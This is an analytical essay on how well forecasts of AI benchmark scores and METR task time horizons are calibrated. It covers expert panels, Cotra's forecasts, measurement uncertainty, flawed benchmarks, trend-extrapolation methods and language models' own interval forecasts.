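In AI Digest's survey, 87.0% of the SWE-bench Verified intervals contained the same number, so the ceiling under Carlini's test was at least 87% for that question. By the same reasoning, it was at least 70% for Cybench, the worst of the five benchmarks. The respondents' ranges therefore overlapped far more than those on Carlini's programming question, even though the respondents claimed only 80% confidence. Luck with the outcomes can't explain the difference, because the ranges already overlapped before anyone knew the scores.

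The difference in stated probability explains only a little of it. With a normal distribution, a 90% interval should be about 28% wider than an 80% one. If Carlini's readers had ignored the difference and given calibrated 80% intervals, their coverage would have been 80%, well above his upper limit of 50%.

Self-selection could explain much more. Carlini made the range part of the question, whereas AI Digest made it optional, and most respondents skipped it. Suppose the 38% who gave intervals had 81% coverage and the others would have had 30%. Coverage for the whole group would then have been about 49%, in line with Carlini's ceiling. Coverage of 30% is low, but it isn't absurd, given that the finance chiefs' 80% intervals contained the outcome 36% of the time.

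Carlini's readers also forecast much further ahead, to 2027 and 2030, while AI Digest's respondents forecast about a year ahead. People who roughly agree about next year's scores can disagree completely about 2030, and if they don't widen their ranges enough to account for this, those ranges overlap less. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters showed a similar weakness, since they were most overconfident in their longest forecasts of output growth.

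The wording of the questions probably affected the spread of forecasts too. AI Digest told respondents the current record, the rules for settling the question and, usually, a human score. A shared starting point like this pulls forecasts together whether or not it makes them more accurate, and on Cybench the starting point was wrong. Carlini's question referred to "a widely recognized competitive programming contest", so some of his readers may have disagreed about which contest would count as well as how good AI would become.

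Self-selection and forecast length seem the most important of these, but the two exercises differ in too many ways to separate their effects. A fairer comparison would require everyone in a survey to give intervals for both one year and several years ahead on the same benchmarks. The present evidence supports some trust in the 80% intervals that benchmark forecasters volunteer for the coming year, but not in their ranges for 2030 or in ranges from people who would rather not have given one.

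## Expert panels and named forecasters on 2026 scores

AI Digest's survey relied on volunteers. A recruited panel of experts, METR staff and Ajeya Cotra have also made forecasts for 2026. Several of these forecasts concern METR's task time horizon, which has no maximum score.

### What a task time horizon measures

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define an AI system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because systems succeed more often on shorter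 tasks. Both horizons measure human working time, and the AI system usually takes several times less. A system's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

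### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Panelists answer five or six questions about once a month. They receive a fee for each survey, and the most accurate can win prizes.

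The organisers chose which experts to invite, which should reduce the self-selection that affected AI Digest's survey, but only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on their lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this and other measured differences barely changed the results, but it can't correct for unmeasured ones, such as how much people enjoy forecasting.

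For numerical questions, LEAP typically collects the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which give a 50% interval. A well-calibrated expert would miss such an interval half the time, so a single miss is even weaker evidence of poor calibration than a miss on an 80% interval. These percentiles also give little information about the tails, where the early MATH forecasts failed. For a normal distribution, the 80% interval is about 1.9 times as wide as the 50% interval, but benchmark forecasts often have a longer tail on one side.

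The institute often summarises a group by its members' median 25th percentile and median 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues warn against reading this pair as an ordinary confidence interval. For example, if three experts give ranges of 10 to 20, 12 to 60 and 40 to 50, the median lower end is 12 and the median upper end is 50, a range that none of them gave.

The panel's answers allow a version of Carlini's test before any outcome is known. Across the questions that asked for percentiles, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. If both follow bell curves and the split is the same on every question, at most 49% of the 50% intervals can contain the outcome. The share reaches 49% only if the outcome falls exactly in the middle of the experts' central forecasts, and it drops to about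 32% if the outcome falls one standard deviation away. Average coverage over many questions would then be well below 50%, which would mean the experts are overprecise.

The split varies between questions, however, and seems to depend on how far ahead the experts are forecasting. When they forecast the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI, their own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 but only 53% for 2030. The experts widened their ranges for 2030, but their disagreement grew proportionally more. By the same calculation as before, the highest possible coverage falls from about 64% to 53%.

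### Two benchmark questions

LEAP's November and December 2025 survey included forecasts of the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but the outcome can't be lower than 33% because the question is about the highest score.

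The jump looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems. The four leading models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem was worth almost 7 percentage points, so the median expert had in effect forecast about two solved problems for 2026 and five for 2030.

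A score of 33% is far above the median forecast for 2026, but the experts' intervals may still have included it. An expert with a median of 14% would have covered it by giving at least a one-in-four chance to a score of 33% or more. We can't tell how many experts did that, because the institute's summary gives no 25th or 75th percentiles for this question. The summary does report that opinions about 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of superforecasters giving central forecasts of at least 60%.

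The second question concerned the longest 80% task time horizon by the end of 2026. LEAP asked it between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's median but below the other two.

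To get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, close to its long-run pace. If it kept doubling at that rate after 8 May, it would reach about 6.6 hours by the end of the year, nearly twice the experts' median. But a jump can also bring forward progress that people expected later, as o3's did on FrontierMath. The institute's summary again leaves out the 25th and 75th percentiles, so even if the final figure were 6.6 hours, readers could not tell how many of the experts' intervals had missed it.

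The same survey asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. These dates are hard to reconcile with the forecasts for 2026. At the pace implied by the experts' median for 2026, the horizon would pass eight hours around September 2027. Some experts may have expected progress to slow down, or doubted that METR would be able to measure such long tasks. Others may have answered the two questions separately. Forecasters can catch this kind of inconsistency before the outcome is known by checking what growth rate each answer requires.

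In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters both predicted that AI models would not reach a certain result on a virology test until far in the future, but existing models had already reached it. Wider intervals would not have helped, because any range of future dates excludes something that has already happened. The superforecasters who apparently overlooked Minerva in the XPT made a similar mistake.

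### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra is unusual in having overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark, according to a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She answered AI Digest's survey on 13 December 2024, and the main exception was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record about a week later. She greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, forecasting about $17 billion when the outcome was about $30 billion. She still came third in the survey, but a high rank is weak evidence of calibration because it only requires being closer than the other entrants.

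On 14 January 2026, Cotra published medians for the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles that form 60% intervals.

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% task time horizon | 15 hours | 24 hours | about 40 hours |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 7% |
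| AI's net favourability in polls | −10 points | +4 points | +8 points |

She gave revenue a long upper tail, with an 80th percentile 2.7 times the median. For the time horizon, the upper end was only about 1.7 times the median, and the lower end was below the median by nearly the same factor. She therefore allowed much more room for a surprise on revenue, which she had underestimated the year before.

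The longest 50% horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra chose 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently.

In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, had concluded on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her January forecast was much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

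When she wrote this, the record was still below the bottom of her interval. She was judging the forecast against a new projection, which depends heavily on the growth rate she assumed. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 32 hours after ten months, which is above her median but inside her interval. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 68 hours, well above the interval. To reach 100 hours, it would have to double about every 3.3 months.

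Cotra also changed her mind because Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours. AI systems had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. These are good reasons to raise the central forecast, but they don't establish that the outcome fell outside the original interval.

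In August, Cotra reviewed ten other forecasts about specific tasks that she had made in January. In each of five fields, she had given AI systems about an 80% chance of being able to do one task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of being able to do a harder one. The results below are from her interim assessment on Planned Obsolescence (2026), which she made with help from two AI models.

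| Field | Task given about 80% | Status on 13 August | Task given about 20% | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not achieved |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not achieved |
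| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably achieved | Make an outstanding ten-hour text game | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Achieved | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra estimated that AI systems were reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That conclusion doesn't follow from the counts alone. By 13 August, 60% of the forecast period had passed. If each task was equally likely to be achieved on any day, her probabilities implied about 3.7 of the ten by then, and AI systems had achieved between two and four, depending on how one treats the probable and ambiguous cases. However, AI systems improve during the year, so the harder tasks should tend to be achieved late. If so, four achievements by August would put progress somewhat ahead of her forecasts.

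### The poll of METR staff

Late in 2025, when the longest 50% horizon on record was 2 hours 42 minutes, a METR employee informally polled colleagues about how long it would be at the end of 2026. On average, twelve people put the chance of a horizon above 16 hours at 68%, and ten put the chance of one above 32 hours at 29%. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve, these figures imply a median of about 22 hours and a 60% interval of about 12 to 39 hours. Cotra's forecast a few weeks later was very similar.

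That agreement adds little confidence, because Cotra and the METR staff were looking at the same short series of measurements. If the trend sped up after January, both forecasts would be too low for the same reason.

The staff's probabilities also assumed that METR would still report a comparable measure at the end of 2026, and the staff gave the question only about a 60% chance of having a clear answer. This caution seems justified, because on 8 May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Nearly all of Cotra's interval lies above 16 hours, so those tasks can't reliably distinguish a result near her median from one beyond her 80th percentile.

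### Checking forecasts early

Several of these verdicts came months before the deadline, and such early checks are biased because a best score can't fall. An early result can prove that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for the year's best score on each of 100 benchmarks. At the end of December, about 80 scores will be inside their intervals, 10 above and 10 below. In June, perhaps four scores have already passed the upper ends of their intervals, and these misses are the only settled cases. The other 96, including the roughly 10 that will finish below their intervals, are undecided because those scores can still rise. Someone who counted only the settled cases would find 0% coverage and conclude that AI progress always exceeds the forecasts.

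Early checks of Cotra's task forecasts have the same bias. By August, an AI system could have achieved a task, but no task could be counted as a failure until the year ended in December. The first results are therefore all successes, which she expected for the tasks she put at 80% but not for those she put at 20%.

The timing of an early result can still be informative. A forecaster's median for a best score should have a 50% chance of being exceeded by the deadline. If the chance of exceeding it is the same each month, a year-long forecast has about a 6% chance of being exceeded in the first month. That would be surprising on a single question chosen in advance, but with twelve independent questions there is a 50% chance that it happens at least once, and early surprises attract the most attention. The LiveCodeBench result therefore counts against the median expert's forecast, but less than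 it would if the panel had forecast only that benchmark.

Asking forecasters for intervals at several dates, as Hypermind did with its four annual deadlines, would allow a better interim check. If a forecaster gives ranges for June, September and December, the June score is final in June and can fall above or below the range for that date.

### Questions still open in December 2026

In early December 2026, nearly all of the year's questions are still open. Good Judgment Open's question on Humanity's Last Exam uses the score on 18 December. Cotra's forecasts and LEAP's 2026 questions on the 80% time horizon and LiveCodeBench Pro run to the end of the year. The final LiveCodeBench Pro score is certain only to be at least 33%. AI Digest ran another survey for 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any interim results. LEAP's benchmark forecasts for 2030 have four years left, although GPT-5.2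 has already matched the median expert's LiveCodeBench forecast for that year.

The time horizon questions may be hard to settle even after the deadline. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations and warned that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately, and had noted that they would change what the horizon measured. Whoever scores her interval will have to decide whether a figure from the new tasks can settle a question she asked about the old ones.

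## Uncertain and changing benchmark scores

The dispute over whether METR's new tasks can settle Cotra's old question matters beyond her own record, because coverage can change when the people settling the questions change what counts as the outcome, even if the forecasts stay the same.

### Rules and test versions

The question about the best MATH score as of June 2023 did not allow calculators. The official score was 69.6%, but that summer researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The middle half of Metaculus's final distribution lay between these two scores, so it was too high under the official rule and would have been too low under a rule that counted the 84.3%. It would have contained the score in the upper 70s that the rules excluded.

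None of these rules is obviously correct. Banning calculators tests a language model's own arithmetic, but someone who wants to know how well AI can solve mathematics problems probably cares more about the 84.3% score.

A benchmark can also change between the forecast and the deadline, as three of the five in AI Digest's survey did. On Cybench the change hardly mattered. The organisers scored the question on 39 of the 40 tasks, and a score of 82% means that the best system solved 32 of them. Including the missing task would have made the score 80% or 82.5%, which affects only intervals that end between those values.

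RE-Bench lost two of its seven tasks, which could matter much more. Suppose the score is a plain average. If the best systems would have scored 0.6 on both missing tasks, the result would have been 0.98 instead of 1.13. If they would have scored 1.5 on both, it would have been 1.24. An 80% interval from 1.0 to 1.4 contains 1.13 and 1.24 but not 0.98.

OSWorld's maintainers changed its tasks during 2025, so the starting score of 24.5% and the final score of 72.6% come from different versions of the test. If, for example, a tenth of the original tasks were impossible until the maintainers repaired them, a system that scored 72.6% on the new version would have scored only about 65% on the old one, and part of the year's apparent progress would have come from the repairs.

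### Who runs the test

A forecast that o3 would score between 20% and 30% on FrontierMath would have been right by OpenAI's figure of about 24% but wrong by Epoch AI's figure of about 19%. Both figures may be correct, because evaluators can give the same model different tools or different amounts of computing time.

Scores can shift even when the same organisation reruns the same tasks. When METR moved its evaluations to new software, it re-tested five models on the old tasks. GPT-4o's 50% task time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Much of this was probably noise, since only GPT-4o and o3 had statistically significant changes in their success rates across tasks.

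### Flawed and leaked questions

By March 2026, OpenAI had concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good test of leading models. Some of its automated checks were flawed, and models had seen solutions to some of its problems in training. Checks that reject correct code lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so it is hard to say whether the 80.9% that settled the 2025 question was too high or too low.

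In separate work, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the benchmark's checks. If half of the passing solutions behind the 80.9% were also unacceptable, the score would fall to about 40%, below the record that respondents started from, and nearly every interval would miss. Scoring the respondents this way would be unfair because they were forecasting the benchmark's own score, but the difference matters to anyone who reads their intervals as forecasts of how much useful programming AI can do.

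### Scores with a ceiling

Flawed questions often keep a benchmark's highest achievable score below 100%. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. GPT-4.1 had already reached 90.2% in 2025. Since the best score to date can't fall, an interval from 90% to 93% would have contained practically every possible later best score.

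Such an interval is narrow and almost certain to contain the result, but it requires little skill. Even well below saturation, an interval that ends at 100% can miss only at its lower end. Ceilings therefore prevent some of the misses that overprecise forecasters would otherwise have, so questions about nearly saturated benchmarks tend to make these forecasters look better calibrated than they are. This doesn't help forecasters who misjudge where the ceiling is. For example, a forecast of 94% to 98% on MMLU would have been almost sure to miss, even though it stayed below 100%.

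AI companies' revenue and task time horizons have no fixed maximum to limit the size of a forecaster's error. A forecaster who expects a horizon of 20 hours can be wrong by a factor of five or ten.

### How precisely METR can measure a time horizon

The time horizon has no maximum value, but METR estimates it from a collection of 228 tasks, of which only five take people 16 hours or more and none takes over 30 hours. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the estimate of its horizon becomes very uncertain, because there are few harder tasks to show where it starts to fail. On an ordinary benchmark, by contrast, the score of a model that solves nearly all the questions settles near the maximum.

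METR gave a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR calculates these ranges by repeatedly resampling its groups of related tasks, the tasks within each group and the model's attempts, then estimating the horizon from each sample. The ranges show how much the estimate might change with a different set of similar tasks.

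Short tasks do little to narrow the uncertainty about the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 critique, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 94% of tasks lasting 16 minutes to 1.1 hours, so its success on the 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost no information about that length. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for the model to 8 or 20 hours.

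The shape of the fitted curve matters too. METR assumes that a model with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve has to become shallower to allow for this. A shallower curve can cross 50% at a longer task length. In a 2026 analysis, METR replaced every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

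The same analysis tried several other reasonable choices:

| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The second row leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. The difference comes almost entirely from a few RE-Bench tasks on which the model did very well.

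The adjustments for task lengths are rough but address a serious weakness. METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at ten hours might take two and a half hours or forty. The tasks with the longest listed times are also likely to include many overestimates, which would make the best models' horizons too long.

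Another correction, accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR's usual method averages only the successful attempts, which can make a hard task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler also calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

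The experts on LEAP forecast the 80% horizon, which is even more sensitive to the choice of curve. METR found that alternative curves could double this horizon for recent models. The median expert's forecast for 2026 was only a little more than double the starting figure, so a change of method alone could produce most of the forecast increase.

### One interval, several verdicts

Suppose a forecaster had given an 80% interval of 8 to 20 hours for Opus 4.6. The published estimate of 12 hours falls inside it, so the forecast counts as a success. But METR's range also allows a true horizon of 6 hours, below the interval, or 40 hours, above it. The chance that the true horizon lies between 8 and 20 hours is about 56% if one treats METR's range as a probability distribution, with half the probability on each side of 12 hours and the logarithm following half a bell curve on each side.

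Whether a forecaster's interval contains the result can also change when METR finds a mistake. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours until March 2026, when it corrected an error in its curve fitting. An interval of 13 to 20 hours would have contained the original estimate but not the corrected one. Revisions to economic data can affect forecasts in the same way.

Measurement errors can make a well-calibrated forecaster's intervals look too narrow. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals run from half the median to twice it, and 80% of true horizons fall inside them. METR's 95% ranges often extend by a factor of two in each direction. With independent errors of that size, only about 72% of METR's published estimates would fall inside the forecaster's intervals. For Opus 4.6, METR's range extends by an average factor of about 3.5, and errors that large would reduce coverage to about 59%.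 To cover 80% of published estimates, the forecaster would have to allow for measurement error as well as uncertainty about progress.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for a question settled on the same tasks that produced the starting score. Replying to the critique, a METR researcher explained that the ranges mainly reflect uncertainty about the choice of tasks, which affects all the models together. If the tasks suit AI systems, the starting and final horizons will both be too long, and the errors will partly cancel when a forecaster extrapolates from one to the other. The researcher still agreed that the task collection could not accurately measure Opus 4.6.

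That protection weakens when the tasks change. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, it also removed 15 and altered 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. A forecast interval of two to three hours for GPT-5 would have contained the old estimate but not the new one.

METR's November 2026 update makes a larger change by adding some tasks that require judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR's researchers then score. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Tasks like this may be closer to real research than programming exercises are, but they rely on human scorers, who may disagree.

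Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using a more flexible curve that predicted results on held-out tasks better. They found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So two forecast intervals with the same ratio between their upper and lower ends can cover very different amounts of progress.

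### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to fix the rules in advance, including the version of the test, the permitted tools, the number of attempts and what happens if the organisers find errors. This prevents people from choosing a convenient outcome later, but it also preserves faults in the test. A rule that forbids corrections would keep OSWorld's broken tasks, and one that forbids tools may exclude the systems that people use.

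Some question-setters cancel a question rather than settle it on a doubtful measurement. This can bias coverage if they cancel most often when AI systems exceed the measurable range. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 100 80% intervals, of which 80 contain the result, 10 are too low and 10 are too high. If the question-setters cancel half of the questions whose intervals were too low, measured coverage rises to 80 out of 95, or 84%. Reports of coverage should therefore include the number of cancelled questions and the reasons for cancelling them.

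Using one evaluator makes scores more comparable, but the evaluator may be slow or leave out important models. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and in mid-2026 its list still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. For a question about the best score, a missing model can only make the outcome too low. A single evaluator's mistakes also affect every forecast it settles.

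Harder tasks would narrow METR's ranges, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if anyone with the right skills were willing to do it. New tasks may also become too easy before they are ready to use. METR and Epoch AI built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but AI systems seem to have partly saturated it while it was still in development, according to the METR researcher who answered the critique.

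One can also score an interval against a distribution of possible outcomes instead of a single number. The interval of 8 to 20 hours would then count as 0.56 of a success instead of a full one. This avoids treating METR's central estimate as exact, but it requires the evaluator to publish a credible distribution, and forecasters have to make their intervals wide enough to cover the uncertainty in the estimate. For Opus 4.6, a central interval would have to run from about 7 to 37 hours to count as 0.8 of a success, even if the forecaster had known METR's published estimate. The question should therefore specify whether forecasters are predicting the model's true horizon or the figure METR will publish.

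## Trend extrapolation, trend breaks and forecast length

Forecasters have to judge how far a score's recent trend will continue, even when everyone agrees how to measure the score. They can calculate an interval from past scores instead of relying on intuition. Researchers have tested such intervals on thousands of forecasts, though mostly of technology costs rather than AI performance.

### Calculating an interval from past scores

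An index of AI capability might rise by 10, 14, 12, 18 and 16 points in five successive years. The average rise is 14 points a year, so the simplest forecast is a further rise of 14 points over the next year and 42 over the next three.

This forecast can go wrong because each future year brings its own surprise, and because five years are too few to pin down the average rise. Surprises in different years partly cancel out. An error in the average never does, so its effect grows in proportion to the forecast length. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, combine the two effects. The standard deviation of the forecast error is

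*K* × √(τ + τ²/*m*)

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past changes used to calculate the average.

In the example, *K* is about 3.2 points and *m* is 5. Because *K* is estimated from five numbers, an 80% interval has to extend about 1.53 of these standard deviations on either side of the forecast, instead of the usual 1.28. The forecast rise is 14 ± 5.3 points after one year, 42 ± 10.6 after three and 140 ± 26.6 after ten.

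A forecaster who treats the average and the spread as exactly known will give narrower intervals. On the same assumptions, their 80% intervals would contain 69% of outcomes one year ahead, 63% three years ahead and 50% ten years ahead. Soll and colleagues found a similar mistake in their experiments.

The formula assumes a random walk, in which each surprise permanently changes the level from which later growth starts. Many analysts instead fit a straight line to all the data and treat each year's distance from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. They also cite evidence that intervals based on the scatter around a fitted model, rather than on real forecast errors, are too narrow.

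This method suits quantities without a maximum. Farmer and Lafond apply it to the logarithm of a technology's cost, and one could do the same with METR's time horizon. On a benchmark scored from 0% to 100%, the interval could soon extend past 100%.

### Testing intervals on the past

Researchers use hindcasting to test a method without waiting years for results. They choose a past year, make a forecast using only earlier data, and compare the forecast with what happened.

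Farmer and Lafond began with 66 cost series and kept the 53 in which costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These series covered products ranging from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, the researchers used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast each later year in the series. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for up to 20 years ahead.

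Some of these costs are far more volatile than others, so the researchers divided each error by that technology's volatility and by the square-root term in the formula. If the method is right, the rescaled errors should follow the same distribution for every technology and forecast length. They did so fairly closely once the researchers allowed for surprises that persist, such as an unusually large fall in cost that continues into the next year. With moderate persistence (a coefficient of 0.5 in their model), this correction hardly affects a one-year interval but widens a three-year interval by about a fifth.

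Several of the series contain clear trend breaks. The method is not designed to predict them, but the test includes the errors they caused. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

The test may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers used each full series to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster in the past could not have known which trends would last. The 13 excluded series included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

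Technologies that improved faster also improved less predictably. In a straight-line fit, the yearly standard deviation was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement, both in logarithms. The logarithm of METR's time horizon has risen by about 1.3 a year, faster than improvement in any of the 53 technologies. If the relationship held at that rate, one standard deviation would be a factor of 2.7 after a year. METR's measurements have followed their trend more closely than that so far, but the fit is a reason to distrust narrow intervals for anything that improves so fast.

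Forecasts can be based on a cause of progress instead of on time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) made full probability distributions from Wright's law and found it only slightly better than a simple time trend. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so production data gave little protection against surprises.

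The closest equivalent for AI is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fits eight curves to four measures of capability. The curves include a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on the later data, then added one more observation and repeated this. It examined forecasts up to 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead and chose six months as the main test.

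This shows which curve came closest, but not how often an 80% interval around it would have contained the outcome. Apparently no one has published a coverage figure for intervals extrapolated from benchmark scores. The longest test period was a year, so the results also provide no direct evidence about forecasts for 2030.

### Experts and models on energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked cost forecasts from experts and models for six energy technologies, made in various earlier years, against actual costs in 2019. The models extrapolated cost trends over either time or production. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their median forecasts were closer too.

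The width of the ranges probably explains part of this. When the researchers compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that earlier reviews had also often found experts seriously overconfident about future technologies.

But for almost every technology, both the experts and the models expected less progress than occurred. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the energy sector as a whole. Past data could not fully reflect a change still under way, and the experts did not anticipate it well enough either. The early AI contests showed a similar pattern, in which nearly all the misses were underestimates.

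Six technologies in one year are a small sample, and the same policies may have made several of them cheaper. Laura Díaz Anadón, one of the researchers, also noted in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covered a particular period and correlated technologies. Experts sometimes overestimate progress, too. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

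Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert judgement and statistical forecasts side by side. A forecaster could first calculate an interval for a benchmark, then adjust it for known facts, such as an upcoming model release. If the adjusted interval is much narrower, the forecaster should be able to name the information that justifies the difference.

### Intervals from language models

Language models can also produce intervals, and for far more questions than any panel of people could. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The outcomes dated from September 2025 to January 2026. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 articles published between January and August 2025.

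None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest, with 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, the sampling error in coverage has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points, so these shortfalls are much too large to be due to chance. If the errors followed a bell curve, Gemini's intervals would have needed to be about 30% wider to reach 90% coverage, and DeepSeek's nearly 90% wider.

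Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when the answer exceeded 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% on questions that took one round of searching to 65% on those that took five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the questions that took more searching were harder, which seems more plausible than that the searching made the forecasts worse.

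The models gave wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, on questions where their errors were larger. Telling models to reason for longer usually helped. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%, although GPT-5.1 did best at a medium reasoning setting.

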